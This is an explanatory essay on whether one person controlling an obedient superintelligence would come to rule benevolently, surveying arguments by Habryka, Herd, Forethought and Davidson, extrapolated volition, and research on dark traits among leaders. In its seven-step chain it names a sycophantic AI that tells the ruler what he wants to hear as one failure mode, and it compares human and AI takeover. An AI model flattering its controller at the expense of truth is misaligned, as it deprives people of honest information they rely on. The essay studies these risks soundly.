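# Would a single human in control of superintelligent AI become benevolent?

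## What is being claimed, and what would count as benevolent?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who work on AI safety have mostly worried about a superintelligence with aims of its own. Another worry is a superintelligence that does exactly what its sole owner wants. Some writers think this could turn out much better than it sounds, because most people, given that position and enough time, would come to use it well.

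The AI in this scenario is obedient, meaning that it reliably does whatever its controller wants and has no moral aims of its own that override the controller. One human, the ruler, controls it, and nobody else has anything that could compete with it.

Rulers have always needed other people. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Workforces of that size have to believe that their work is at least acceptable. A ruler with millions of AI workers would not need to convince anyone. If the AI could also cure diseases and halt ageing, the ruler would hold secure power, meaning power that does not depend on anyone's labour or loyalty and that no rival, revolt, illness or death threatens. The question is hard largely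 because no one in history has had such power.

The question matters because AI that follows instructions may be easier to build than AI with good values of its own, which requires someone to decide what good values are and then get a machine to hold them. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Herd (2026) considers it fairly likely that the first very capable systems will follow instructions and that one person or a small group will give the instructions. If that would be disastrous, that is a reason to slow down or to work harder on AI with values of its own. If it would be tolerable, an unpleasant person winning the race looks less frightening than nobody controlling the AI. Herd is guardedly optimistic about a single ruler but would still prefer that nobody build such AI until there are better plans for it.

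### What a person would want on reflection

A woman orders a walnut cake for a friend's birthday. The baker knows that the friend is allergic to nuts. The woman asked for walnut cake, but in an ordinary sense she wants a cake that her friend can eat, and she would change the order if she knew about the allergy.

In the AI safety literature, this second kind of wanting is called "volition". Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man named Fred who asks for box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, where the diamond is.

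A missing fact is the easy case, but Yudkowsky also asks what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, but this is an excuse and Fred's real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to be free of his hatred. If Fred grew in the way he hopes to, he would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

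A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought better and had reflected as they would wish to. Reflection means examining and revising one's own values with more knowledge, time and argument. Strictly speaking, *coherent* extrapolated volition (CEV) is the combined version for all of humanity, built from the wishes that many people would strongly agree on after extrapolation, but many writers also use "CEV" for one person's extrapolated volition.

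Two of Yudkowsky's rough measures, distance and spread, are useful for thinking about a ruler. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self. The woman with the cake would agree immediately, but a dictator today might not understand the opinions they would hold after ten thousand years of study. Spread is how much the extrapolation's results could vary, leaving no single answer to what the person would want.

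### Three standards of benevolence

People who disagree about the ruler are often grading on different scales.

The lowest standard is that the future be better than human extinction. Habryka (2026) applies roughly this test in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, comparing the future with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. A future could meet this standard and still be far worse for most people than the world they live in now. Habryka allows that a vengeful ruler might torment personal enemies forever, but argues that this would not outweigh the good elsewhere unless the ruler kept creating new victims in vast numbers. One commenter on the essay replied that a single person's eternal torture would be worse than having no future at all. Another rated Putin's control of superintelligent AI below extinction, citing s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical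 scale.

A more demanding standard is that everyone alive lives well, including the enemies in the dungeon. This is probably what most people have in mind when they call a ruler benevolent. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes such a world, which it calls a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Herd defines a good outcome as one with high total approval, both from those who live in that future and from many of the most thoughtful people alive now. This standard is similar but a little weaker, because total approval can be high even if a minority is miserable.

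Under a single ruler, people might be free to do nearly anything and yet have no say over whether that freedom continues. Hadshar counts losing any meaningful say as a harm in itself, separate from whatever the powerful then do. Someone who agrees will doubt that people can live fully well under even the kindest ruler.

The highest standard is that the future be close to the best possible. Forethought measures this against a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great one has at least half. These percentages come from comparing gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a coin-flip between it and early extinction would be better than getting the other for certain.

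On this scale, a happy world can score very badly. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model that multiplies several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1, to get the value of the future. The factors might include how many beings exist, what their lives are like and how society treats digital minds. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product of five averages only 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the alternatives scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9% scores 0.48, about fourteen times as much.

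If the same five factors were added instead of multiplied, the future at the 75th percentile would be worth about two thirds of the excellent one. So someone who thinks that one serious flaw cannot spoil everything else will be much less alarmed by the gap between a happy world and a near-best one.

The verdict on rule by one person can depend on the standard used. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that somewhere between ten thousand and a million powerholders would be best for reaching a near-best future, if they differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen people do. A single ruler is far below that range, but could still give everybody a pleasant life.

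### The first years and the settled state

Whether a ruler counts as benevolent also depends on when they are judged. Herd is mainly interested in how the ruler ends up after decades or centuries of safety, and allows that everyone might first have to celebrate "Samday" every week for a decade or a millennium. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, calls a person "CEV-nice" if they would ultimately become a benevolent god, even if they would commit a few atrocities first.

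The ruler's later improvement comes too late for the victims of those atrocities, but the first century is a tiny part of the whole to someone who gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live. Either view is reasonable. But "the ruler would become benevolent" and "people would be safe under the ruler" are different claims, and evidence for the first may give little support to the second.

### The claim as a chain

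The optimistic argument has seven steps, and each could fail.

1. The ruler starts with some goodwill, which means wishing others well more than wishing them harm, however weakly. This fails if there is a strong selection effect, in which the route to power favours cruel or callous people, so that those who arrive are not typical.
2. Secure power does not destroy the goodwill. This fails if having everyone at one's mercy breeds contempt or a taste for domination, even when nobody is a threat.
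3. The AI informs the ruler truthfully. This fails if the AI is sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them, whether its training made it so or the ruler ordered it.
4. The ruler listens and reflects. This fails if the ruler has no wish to re-examine their convictions and uses the AI only to get more of what they already want.
5. Reflection improves the ruler's values. Some people expect this because they believe in convergence, the thesis that different people who reflect well enough arrive at the same or similar values. It fails if reflection only turns people into more consistent versions of what they already were.
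6. Those values, applied at scale, give a good world. This fails if a well-meaning ruler overlooks something enormous, such as the suffering of digital minds.
7. Nothing irreversible goes wrong first. This fails if there is an early lock-in, a decision that fixes values or institutions so firmly that later changes of mind cannot undo it, or if the ruler kills people whom a wiser ruler would have spared.

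A long chain of reasoning is less likely to hold than its individual steps suggest. If each of the seven steps had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all seven holding would be only about 48%.

That figure is too pessimistic for the more modest forms of the claim. A ruler with ordinary goodwill could tell the AI to give everyone a good life and never reflect on anything again. If the AI carried out the order well, everyone might live well. Only the near-best standard requires the ruler's values to improve. Some failures would also be temporary, since a ruler who will not listen to criticism this year has centuries in which to reconsider. Much of the optimism depends on that time, so lock-in is a serious problem for the argument because it takes the time away.

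### Two versions of the claim

The claim has two versions, one about the ruler's extrapolated volition and one about what the ruler would actually do.

Habryka defends the version about extrapolated volition. In the essay, Putin can learn any fact, make himself smarter and wiser, and no longer has to do anything to stay in power. A commenter objected that if the real Putin had all the power, the likely result would be "much dumber" than his extrapolated volition. Habryka agreed that this was true of most worlds where Putin ends up in power, but said the essay was not an argument about those worlds. Herd addresses the more ambitious version and predicts what real people would do.

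The claim about how a ruler would actually behave is harder to defend than the claim about what their extrapolated self would want. An extrapolated person knows the truth and has reflected on it by definition, whereas a real ruler has to ask the question, put up with the answer and then act on it. Forethought reports in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of people who read its drafts thought even a global dictatorship had a good chance of leading to a mostly-great future. The essay is more doubtful, partly because a real ruler may not take those steps. Someone buying their partner a birthday present, for example, will probably still buy it even if they strongly suspect that they would spend the money differently after countless years of ethical reflection.

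If the claim is about extrapolated volition, the outcome can also vary widely. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* imagines Hitler acquiring godlike knowledge and godlike control over his own mind. If he gains the knowledge first, he learns that the Jews did not cause the things he blamed on them, and his hatred loses its basis. If he gains the self-control first, he may notice that learning could change him, and fix his ideology in place before he learns anything. The same man ends up with opposite values depending on the order, and it isn't obvious which values he would "really" want.

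An obedient AI acts on the ruler's decisions, so the ruler's extrapolated volition has no influence on the world unless the ruler decides to consult it. Yudkowsky illustrated this practical problem in 2004 with a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway once Fred orders it to stop talking back. He thought that giving Fred such a genie would not be helping him, and would differ little from murdering him.

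## Why do some people expect a secure ruler to act well?

The optimists think rulers have behaved badly for reasons that an obedient superintelligence would remove, and that most people are decent enough without those reasons. They mostly don't think that powerful people are nice. Habryka made this case in April 2026 in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, hoping that someone else would later make it better. Herd made a longer and more ambitious case later that year in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. A third writer on the same online forum conjectures about what would happen to a ruler over thousands or millions of years.

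Habryka makes the most modest claim, which is only that being a dictator, a ruthless chief executive or a scammer doesn't make someone's extrapolated volition (what they would want given endless knowledge and security) worse than that of a random non-human mammal, or of a current chatbot reflecting without supervision. This doesn't rely on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. Habryka thinks most animals and most AI systems, given the same knowledge and security, would end up wanting things very distant from what humans want, and that humans might drift far from one another too. Someone could accept all of this and still dread a future controlled by Putin.

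### Why rulers have been cruel

Habryka draws on *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular political science book about how rulers stay in office. A dictator who depends on a small circle of generals and officials has to buy them off, crush potential rivals and keep everyone else too weak to revolt. A kinder person would have to do much of this too to keep the job, so a dictator's actions partly reflect what the job demands. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. Putin probably does enjoy adoration and respect, which people can give him without suffering.

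Herd also blames ignorance and greed for some of the harm rulers do. In the "Ryazan miracle", a Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd estimates that under dictatorships, famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, and a ruler with a competent and honest AI would not make such mistakes.

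Herd concedes that this ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler did not want but was willing to accept. This matters because a ruler who knows that people are starving and carries on anyway may not be malicious, but better information would not have saved the victims.

Herd's main example of greed is late Russian serfdom. Nobles lived off their serfs' labour and would have been much poorer without it. Some of the worst abuse seems to have come when nobles facing ruin demanded more from their serfs, while sadism appears to have been rare. Herd concludes that the nobles cared a little about their serfs' welfare but usually cared more about money. If an AI can produce anything the ruler wants, even a little care could be enough, because the ruler would give up almost nothing by being generous. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* also cites abundance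 in suggesting that most people might end up all right even under the most extreme dictatorship.

Herd says everything in the serfdom example came from asking two AI models about the period, so it's better to read the example as an illustration than as evidence.

### How bad powerful people are to begin with

The job may explain much of a ruler's cruelty, and Habryka thinks we systematically overestimate how bad rulers are as people. People everywhere tend to believe that their enemies' leaders are evil and their own are just, and they can't all be right. Habryka also blames a "devil's horns" effect, in which we assume that someone who is bad in one way must be bad in every way. Habryka's example is true crime podcasts, which are notorious for exaggerating the depravity of the people they cover.

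Habryka accepts that ruthless people are more likely to end up running autocracies. But getting there takes rare ability, so most of the selection has to be for competence, which leaves less selection for cruelty. Habryka guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile of evil, which would mean that about three people in a random group of thirty are at least as bad.

Habryka points out that Putin and Xi Jinping have friends. They almost certainly love some people and want them to do well, and they find beauty in many of the same things as everyone else. If they are patriotic, they want their country to prosper. Habryka expects that for the vast majority of humans, including those we would call bad, reflecting on these attachments would lead to a world full of happy and recognisably human lives.

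Herd thinks powerful people are modestly worse than average, "enough to worry about but not despair over". Most of them look after their children and pets and try to do some charitable work. Herd counts anyone with goodwill as "basically good", and thinks most people diagnosed with psychopathy would qualify. A taste for power or dominance is a partly separate trait, so someone could have plenty of goodwill and still insist on being in charge.

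Other people's guesses about how many humans would fail this test vary widely. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, the reply to Habryka, guesses that between 5% and 50% of people value the suffering of others for its own sake and would go on hurting people even when perfectly secure. A more optimistic commenter on the reply guesses that only about 1% of people would have more sadism than empathy when under no pressure, but thinks such people are overrepresented among those who seek power, and so puts the risk of getting one as ruler at about 10%. Another commenter distinguishes people who would torment a few enemies from people who would want suffering on a vast scale, and puts the second group below 5%.

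Habryka's argument depends heavily on these numbers. If Putin really is at the 90th percentile, he is probably not a monster if 5% of people would be monsters as rulers, but he probably is if 20% would be. The reply makes essentially this objection. Habryka relies heavily on the idea that Putin would have to be a rare exception, which isn't true if monsters are common. Nobody has measured how common they are, and it isn't obvious how anyone could without putting people in the ruler's position.

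### What security might do to a person

The argument so far is only that the ruler would no longer have reasons to be cruel. Herd goes further and predicts that the ruler would become a better person, writing that "secure power probably purifies".

Herd assumes that most people are ethically flexible, and that their circumstances shape how they act and eventually what they are like. Threat and competition bring out the worst in them. Rulers so far have often faced torture and death, for themselves and their families, if they lost power. Secure power would remove that fear, leaving nothing to trigger the ruler's defensive and competitive instincts, so the ruler would behave better. And since people change more over a lifetime than we usually assume, after enough decades of behaving better the ruler would become a better person.

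Herd gives several reasons to expect a secure ruler to become more benevolent. Happy people rarely abuse those in their power, and a ruler could become happy by asking the AI how. Most people would rather be remembered as a great hero than as a great villain if both are equally easy. Grudges are hard to keep up for centuries. The ruler would also hear criticism, including that they are a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask the AI whether the critics had a point. Herd thinks people grow when they face criticism from a position of safety. He says the ruler would likely end up adopting roughly "libertarian utilitarianism", leaving other people free and trying to make their lives go well, while keeping plenty of resources for pet projects.

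But Herd uses "purify" narrowly, to mean that the ruler's beliefs and values become more coherent. Herd says this is very good news if those values are good on balance, and very bad news if they are bad on balance. On this definition, security can only strengthen the values a ruler already has, and can't create goodwill in someone who has none. Herd's argument therefore depends almost as heavily as Habryka's on what the ruler is like at the start.

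The evidence for the safety premise is thin. Herd says that the psychological literature supports it indirectly and that history can't test it directly. The commenter who guessed 1% offered the closest thing to a test, a very rough look at hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure. About half seemed to have ruled well, while the other half had fallen under the influence of the nobles around them and neglected the commoners. Someone else pointed out that the story of the good king with wicked advisers is very old, and that people have obvious incentives to tell it whether or not it is true.

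### Company and knowledge over very long times

Humans want company, so a ruler who can have anything will presumably choose to have it, at least while they remain recognisably human. The third optimist's conjecture is that this company slowly makes the ruler kinder, in two ways.

One argument starts from the desire to share understanding with someone. People like to look at the same thing together, to understand and be understood, and to do things that neither could do alone. A puppet can't offer this, because the other person needs a mind that can surprise you and some say over their own future. A ruler who wants this kind of company therefore has a reason, perhaps a faint one, to leave some people free. That reason could extend to others, because those people have ties of their own, ways of thinking spread from person to person, and in the long run everyone is connected. The optimist isn't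 sure that an immortal Genghis Khan, a thousand years after conquering the whole world, would still want to see only broken minds around him.

The optimist also expects knowledge to make the ruler more compassionate. It's easy to hate people you know almost nothing about. Learning one more fact about them might make you hate them more, but it is much harder to go on hating someone as you learn everything about them. So the capacity for compassion should grow faster with knowledge than the capacity for hatred does. The optimist admits an exception, since knowing exactly what you value helps someone who wants to hurt you as badly as possible.

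The boldest version of the conjecture is that perhaps only ten thousand people alive today, about one in 800,000, would produce a world that was still worse than nothing after a million years of their rule, and perhaps nobody would. The optimist accepts that Genghis might spend the first two hundred years killing and raping.

One critic objected that spouses know each other better than almost anyone, yet many divorce and end up bitter enemies. The optimist replied that the conjecture is about people's capacity for love over thousands of years, so divorce statistics don't refute it. The critic noticed that this also puts the conjecture beyond any evidence we could collect. We can sometimes reason well about things that have never happened, but the case for the conjecture then depends entirely on that reasoning, which assumes that the ruler stays human and keeps independent people around.

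Another critic doubted that a ruler would do either. Rulers could alter their own minds, or live among hand-picked friends, real or artificial, who never challenged them. The critic gave the example of a racist whose friends are all racists, since such groups don't seem to reform on their own. The optimist imagined the same group a very long time later. They have shut everyone else away in an enclosure, so they have no one around to look down on, and race gradually stops mattering in their daily lives. They get absorbed in mathematics and literature, eventually notice that the people in the enclosure are interesting in all the same ways, and invite them to join in. This could happen, but the group could also simply forget about the enclosure.

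### Cruelty that serves no purpose

None of these arguments works well for a ruler who enjoys hurting people. Commenters pressed Habryka on this more than anything else. Some people get a thrill from terrorising others that they can't get from respect, and plenty of people like having some group it is acceptable to be cruel to. A ruler who built a world around such tastes would make people suffer on purpose.

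Habryka has two replies. First, a taste for terror probably doesn't grow with the resources available, so a ruler might keep some victims nearby but is unlikely to want a galaxy of them. Second, a mind designed from scratch for a single purpose, such as admiring the ruler or losing battles against them, might have very little capacity for suffering, which probably exists because it was useful in evolution. Habryka compares such minds to the ideal cow for producing meat, which would be a mass of muscle and fat that grows by itself, or something more like a factory, rather than a conscious animal. If some suffering did turn up, a ruler who cared even minutely about it could have it designed away.

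The argument about cows is a guess about which minds can suffer, which we can't currently check. It also doesn't help with a ruler who wants a victim who really suffers. Habryka accepts this, but thinks that such people are very rare even at the top of authoritarian states, and that reports to the contrary usually come from propaganda. Habryka puts the chance that Putin actively loves torture at about 3%. Habryka considers neither reply enormously strong, but thinks the two together justify more than 90% confidence in Putin's case.

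One commenter tried to support this view by suggesting that a sadist wants only the feeling of power and would happily have it without a victim. Habryka rejected the argument because, by the same logic, every wish would be a wish for a pleasant feeling, and most people wouldn't swap their lives for artificial bliss.

Hatred could also work like a compulsion. A ruler who hates a man named Bob might have him tortured, be furious that he isn't suffering more, and start making copies of him because no amount of suffering is enough. To Habryka, this looks like a malfunction that the ruler would want to fix after reflection. The commenter who raised the example agreed that some people would, but said others would see that calm reflection might lead them to spare Bob. They would make sure to reflect in a way that kept him in pain, which is a form of lock-in.

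A selfish ruler might also do a lot of harm without hating anyone. One commenter imagined a ruler who stores nearly all reachable resources to prolong their own life, and keeps a small court whose members live and die at the ruler's whim. The terror would then be on about the same scale as anything good. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children and wants their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos. That may be true, but a ruler can love their own descendants and still treat everyone else as objects.

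### The estimates and what they rest on

Herd gives a 90–99% chance of good to very good outcomes if one powerful person gains control of a superintelligence and keeps it for as long as they like. For the people most likely to get control, Herd puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1–10%. Together, these ranges leave almost no probability for a permanently mediocre future. Herd thinks such futures are unlikely because it is hard to imagine a universe full of suburbs, or one lonely trillionaire touring empty planets by superyacht, with nobody ever changing their mind. Herd calls this "an awfully weak means of reasoning", which seems fair, since finding a dull future hard to imagine is not much evidence against it.

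Herd also lists ways this could go wrong. A truly horrible person could get control and never improve, whatever safety, joy or information they had. A basically good ruler could make an enormous moral mistake, such as failing to recognise that some AIs are sentient, and never correct it. Somebody who isn't especially bad could want something strange, like a universe of brutal competition between unenhanced humans, or an empty universe to be alone in. A ruler might use mind control to get adulation, though Herd suspects adulation loses much of its appeal when it is forced. Rulers might also erase whole cultures or halt moral progress. Herd takes the second risk more seriously, but expects boredom or curiosity to restart moral progress eventually.

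Herd, Habryka and the third optimist all assume that nearly everyone starts with some care for others, and that this care would matter more once a ruler had nothing to fear. They differ over how much the ruler has to change. Habryka's argument requires a person's ordinary attachments to survive reflection, while Herd expects people to improve when they are safe and the third optimist expects them to improve through the influence of others. A ruler who lived entirely among flatterers would seriously weaken the third optimist's argument and weaken Herd's somewhat less. Habryka's would be unaffected because it concerns what the ruler would want after learning the truth.

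The best-supported premise is that holding on to power has required cruelty, because political scientists have studied how that works. The claim that people exaggerate the wickedness of their enemies is also plausible. Inferring a good future from these premises relies mainly on intuition about what people are like underneath. Part of that inference depends on whether people would, on reflection, prefer to keep believing false things, and Habryka wondered whether a simple survey could settle this.

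Herd found almost no other close analysis of the question and says that people have "barely started" on it. Herd's essay grew out of a written debate with another forum member, cousin_it. Each wrote a statement in private, then they exchanged statements and revised them to answer each other. After about ten rounds over a month, they published the final pair, still in disagreement. cousin_it argued from history that the larger the gap in power, the worse rulers have treated their subjects. Herd mostly argued that giving everyone their own world-threatening AI would be worse than giving it to one person, and came to think that the two of them had largely been making separate points. Both would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence at all.

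### "The real dictatorship has never been tried"

One commenter on Herd's essay thought the argument amounted to wishful thinking and the claim that "the real dictatorship has never been tried", a joke about defenders of communism who say that no failed communist state was really communist. If no past ruler counts as evidence because none was secure enough, no atrocity can count against the theory.

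The commenter's more substantial objection was that Herd has only shown that the powerful are evil in the ordinary way, willing to do great harm to others for a small benefit to themselves. Herd shows that powerful people usually hurt others for money or sex, and rarely out of pure sadism, but good people want money and sex too. They are good because they won't hurt anyone to get them, even when it's tempting.

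Herd replied that the commenter had missed the argument. In Herd's view, even powerful people are usually fairly normal psychologically and have more empathy than sadism, and that is enough for the future to be good on average. Herd argued that profit would no longer be a motive, because a single superintelligence could outproduce everyone else by any margin. Herd had also said repeatedly that putting one person in control was not a safe option.

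This is a good answer about profit, and it answers part of the joke, since Herd can say exactly what would be different this time. But it doesn't deal with pleasure. Some people would still enjoy having others at their mercy, even though a superintelligence makes it pointless to hurt people for their labour or land. Herd says elsewhere in the discussion that a ruler who wasn't very sadistic would rather have lovers who liked and respected them. But in Herd's account of the Russian nobles, sexual exploitation of serfs was probably not rare, and the motive was neither sadism nor money.

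## What kind of person would end up in control?

Herd and Habryka make a claim about most people, but the person who ends up in sole control of a superintelligence won't be chosen at random. The process of gaining control may favour people with little or no goodwill. How much this matters depends on how common such people are and how much better they are than everyone else at getting power.

### How common are cruel people?

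Psychologists mostly study malevolence through a few "dark traits". Psychopathy combines a lack of empathy and guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a need for admiration and a readiness to exploit people. Machiavellianism is manipulating others for one's own ends without caring whether it is right. People with one of these traits tend to have the others. Each trait comes in degrees, so estimates of how many people are psychopaths depend on where researchers set the cutoff.

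*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira et al., 2021) pooled 15 studies with a total of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. It estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths, though the individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. The estimate was only 1.2% in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised or its shorter version. For the full checklist, a rater interviews the person, reviews files and other sources, and scores 20 items for a total between 0 and 40, with 30 or more usually counting as psychopathy. Most of the other studies used self-report questionnaires.

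The lower number isn't necessarily the better one, because researchers developed the checklist on prisoners. It has items on juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so a callous person who has never been in trouble with the police will score lower. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry most about people like this. Someone who is cruel, grandiose and manipulative but has good impulse control may never get a diagnosis or a conviction.

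Sadism is more relevant to the argument, because a merely callous ruler who already has everything has no reason to hurt anyone. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) reports a rate of about 7% for "everyday sadism" in student samples, and suggests the true rate may be higher because people don't like admitting to it. But everyday sadism is mild, the sort reflected in the popularity of violent films and brutal sports. People who score high on sadism questionnaires also don't always behave sadistically in laboratory experiments, which often use bugs that participants believe they are grinding up.

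*What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits and the long-term future, cites a survey of more than 37,000 people in which over 16% agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. This sounds more like a wish for revenge than a general love of suffering, and "some people" could mean just one person. It suggests that a ruler who would make a few enemies suffer is much more likely than one who would want billions of victims. The essay also reports that about 3% of people who took surveys on a website about dark traits gave answers that, taken together, would be worrying in someone with influence over very powerful AI, though people who choose to take such surveys may not be typical.

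None of this research measured whether a person would wish others more harm than good when nothing threatened them. The data are compatible with the previous section's guess of 1%, but also with 5%. It would be hard to use any of these studies to defend 50%, the top of the range that Habryka's critic gave.

### Do such people rise?

The best evidence comes from workplaces. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Both correlations were weak, which in psychology usually means around 0.1 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). For comparison, DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) cite earlier work that found an effect size of 0.21 for intelligence and leadership, and between 0.16 and 0.24 for ordinary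 personality traits.

The link with becoming a leader held for men but nearly vanished for women. It also depended on what counted as leading. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reports that psychopathic people had held more leadership positions, but their peers didn't rate them any higher as informal leaders. Perhaps they are better at getting appointed than at getting people to follow them.

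Some of their advantage may have nothing to do with malice. In announcing the results, Iowa State University (2018) split psychopathy at work into boldness, impulsiveness and meanness. Boldness is probably the attractive part. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of dark traits in organisations, links boldness to effective leadership but links other psychopathic traits to abusive management and unethical decisions. Narcissism looks similar. In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders, which their extraversion could explain, but were no better or worse at leading.

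Prevalence figures suggest much stronger selection, but the evidence is thin. Sanz-García and colleagues found psychopathy in 12.9% of people sampled from organisations and 1.9% of people sampled from the community, a ratio of almost seven. The higher figure comes from only three studies, with 668 people in total. Their samples were American managers and executives, purchasing professionals, and staff at an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom had junior jobs. The rate was also higher among university students than in the community, at 8.1%, though most students aren't in positions of power.

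Selection for psychopathy in ordinary management looks real but small. It could still matter a lot at the very top, because a weak correlation has a larger effect at the extremes than in the middle. Suppose, for illustration, that cruelty and success at gaining power both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.1. The cruellest 1% of people would then be about twice as common among the most successful 1% as in the general population. Among the most successful one in a million, they would be slightly over three times as common, or almost nine times if the correlation were 0.2.

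Nobody knows whether the correlation holds at that level of power, and it may even reverse. Landay and Harms suggest that leaders may do best with moderate psychopathic tendencies, because some boldness helps with hard decisions but too much recklessness and nastiness produces fear rather than results.

Politicians are a closer comparison, but the evidence about them is weaker. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians. In one study of candidates in elections around the world between 2016 and 2018, each additional point in experts' psychopathy ratings was associated with a 6% higher share of the vote. Other studies found that voters liked candidates less the stronger their dark traits seemed. Experts also rated leaders with autocratic leanings higher on dark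 traits than mainstream leaders.

About 80% of the studies relied at least partly on people judging politicians from a distance. When American voters rated Donald Trump's Machiavellianism, strong Democrats gave an average of 6.5 and strong Republicans 3.8. This is roughly what Habryka would predict, since people think the worst of their opponents' leaders. Experts may be less partisan, but they know what an autocrat has done when they rate the autocrat's character, so a high score may reflect only those actions. Althaus and Baumann admit that their own examples have a similar problem, because historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm.

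### Judging the person who would take over

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that to predict how a human would behave after taking over the world, we have to consider the kind of person who would actually do it, not the average person. Because people vary enormously in how kind they are, this person could be far less kind than average. Davidson expects whoever seizes power for themselves and a small group to be self-obsessed and high in dark traits.

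A made-up example shows how much this can change the odds. Suppose that 1% of people have more sadism than goodwill, and that each of them is 10 times as likely as anyone else to reach control. In a group of 10,000, this is like a lottery in which the 100 sadists hold ten tickets each and the 9,900 others hold one each. The sadists hold 1,000 of the 10,900 tickets, so the chance that the ruler is one of them is about 9%. If they are only 5 times as likely to reach control, they hold 500 of 10,400 tickets, and the chance is about 5%.

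The starting percentage matters just as much. If 5% of people are sadists and they are 10 times as likely as others to gain control, the chance of a sadist in control rises to about a third. The commenter who started with 1% of people and arrived at a 10% risk of a sadistic ruler was in effect assuming that sadists are 11 times as likely to gain control. Herd's estimate of a 1–10% chance of a very bad outcome is consistent with a starting figure of 1%. It is consistent with 5% only if sadists are hardly more likely than others to gain control, or if most of them would improve once they were secure.

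Davidson points out that whether someone seizes power depends more on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom than on what they want in the long term. An idealist who is sure of being right might also do it. So we should expect the person who takes over to be unusually willing to break rules. That suggests they would treat anyone in their way badly, but it tells us less about what they would do with the world afterwards.

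Davidson agrees with Herd and Habryka that even people with dark traits would have less reason to behave badly once they were secure. The exceptions are sadism and revenge, which Davidson thinks could make a human takeover especially bad.

### Does the climb reward cruelty or only tolerate it?

Nobody in this debate denies that people sometimes get power by hurting others, but in the online argument that followed Habryka's essay, one commenter objected that this gives no advantage to people who enjoy doing so. Baseball players have to run to get on base, the commenter said, but that doesn't mean people who love running have an edge at baseball. Someone answered that they have a slight edge, because they run more and so get better at it. The first commenter replied that running takes time away from batting and fielding, and that anyone who mainly wants to run will take up athletics instead.

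The same reasoning suggests that a sadist should lose to a rival who is equally ruthless but gets no pleasure from cruelty. The sadist will pick fights that aren't worth winning and get a bad reputation, which makes it harder to find allies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) offers some support. Across 245 samples of workers, people who were more psychopathic or Machiavellian tended to do their jobs worse.

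Habryka argues in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that positions of great power are so competitive that the people who hold them must have largely intact minds, which should rule out people whose hatred or fanaticism has taken over everything else. A commenter replied that some people might restrain themselves until they are safe and then stop, and might even seek power so that they can stop. The commenter cited Stalin and the Kim dynasty, who became more brutal once nobody could check them, though power itself may have changed them.

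The other side thinks ruthlessness is a large part of the ability that wins. One of Habryka's critics expects rulers to be selected for callousness "first and foremost". Another knows several people who won scholarships for their "leadership potential", and says they love crushing other people's wills and boast of being cold-blooded killers in business and amateur sport. That is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how selectors can mistake dominance for ability, or want dominance itself.

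Selection may also depend less on competence than Habryka assumes. If the effect size for intelligence is only 0.21, much of what decides who leads must be something else, such as luck, connections, or wanting the job. Wanting it may matter most. Very few people ever try to become dictators, so the traits that make someone try could matter more than the traits that help them succeed. Althaus and Baumann note that narcissism and Machiavellianism often come with an obsession with power, and even the commenter with the baseball comparison agreed that sadists might seek powerful positions as an outlet.

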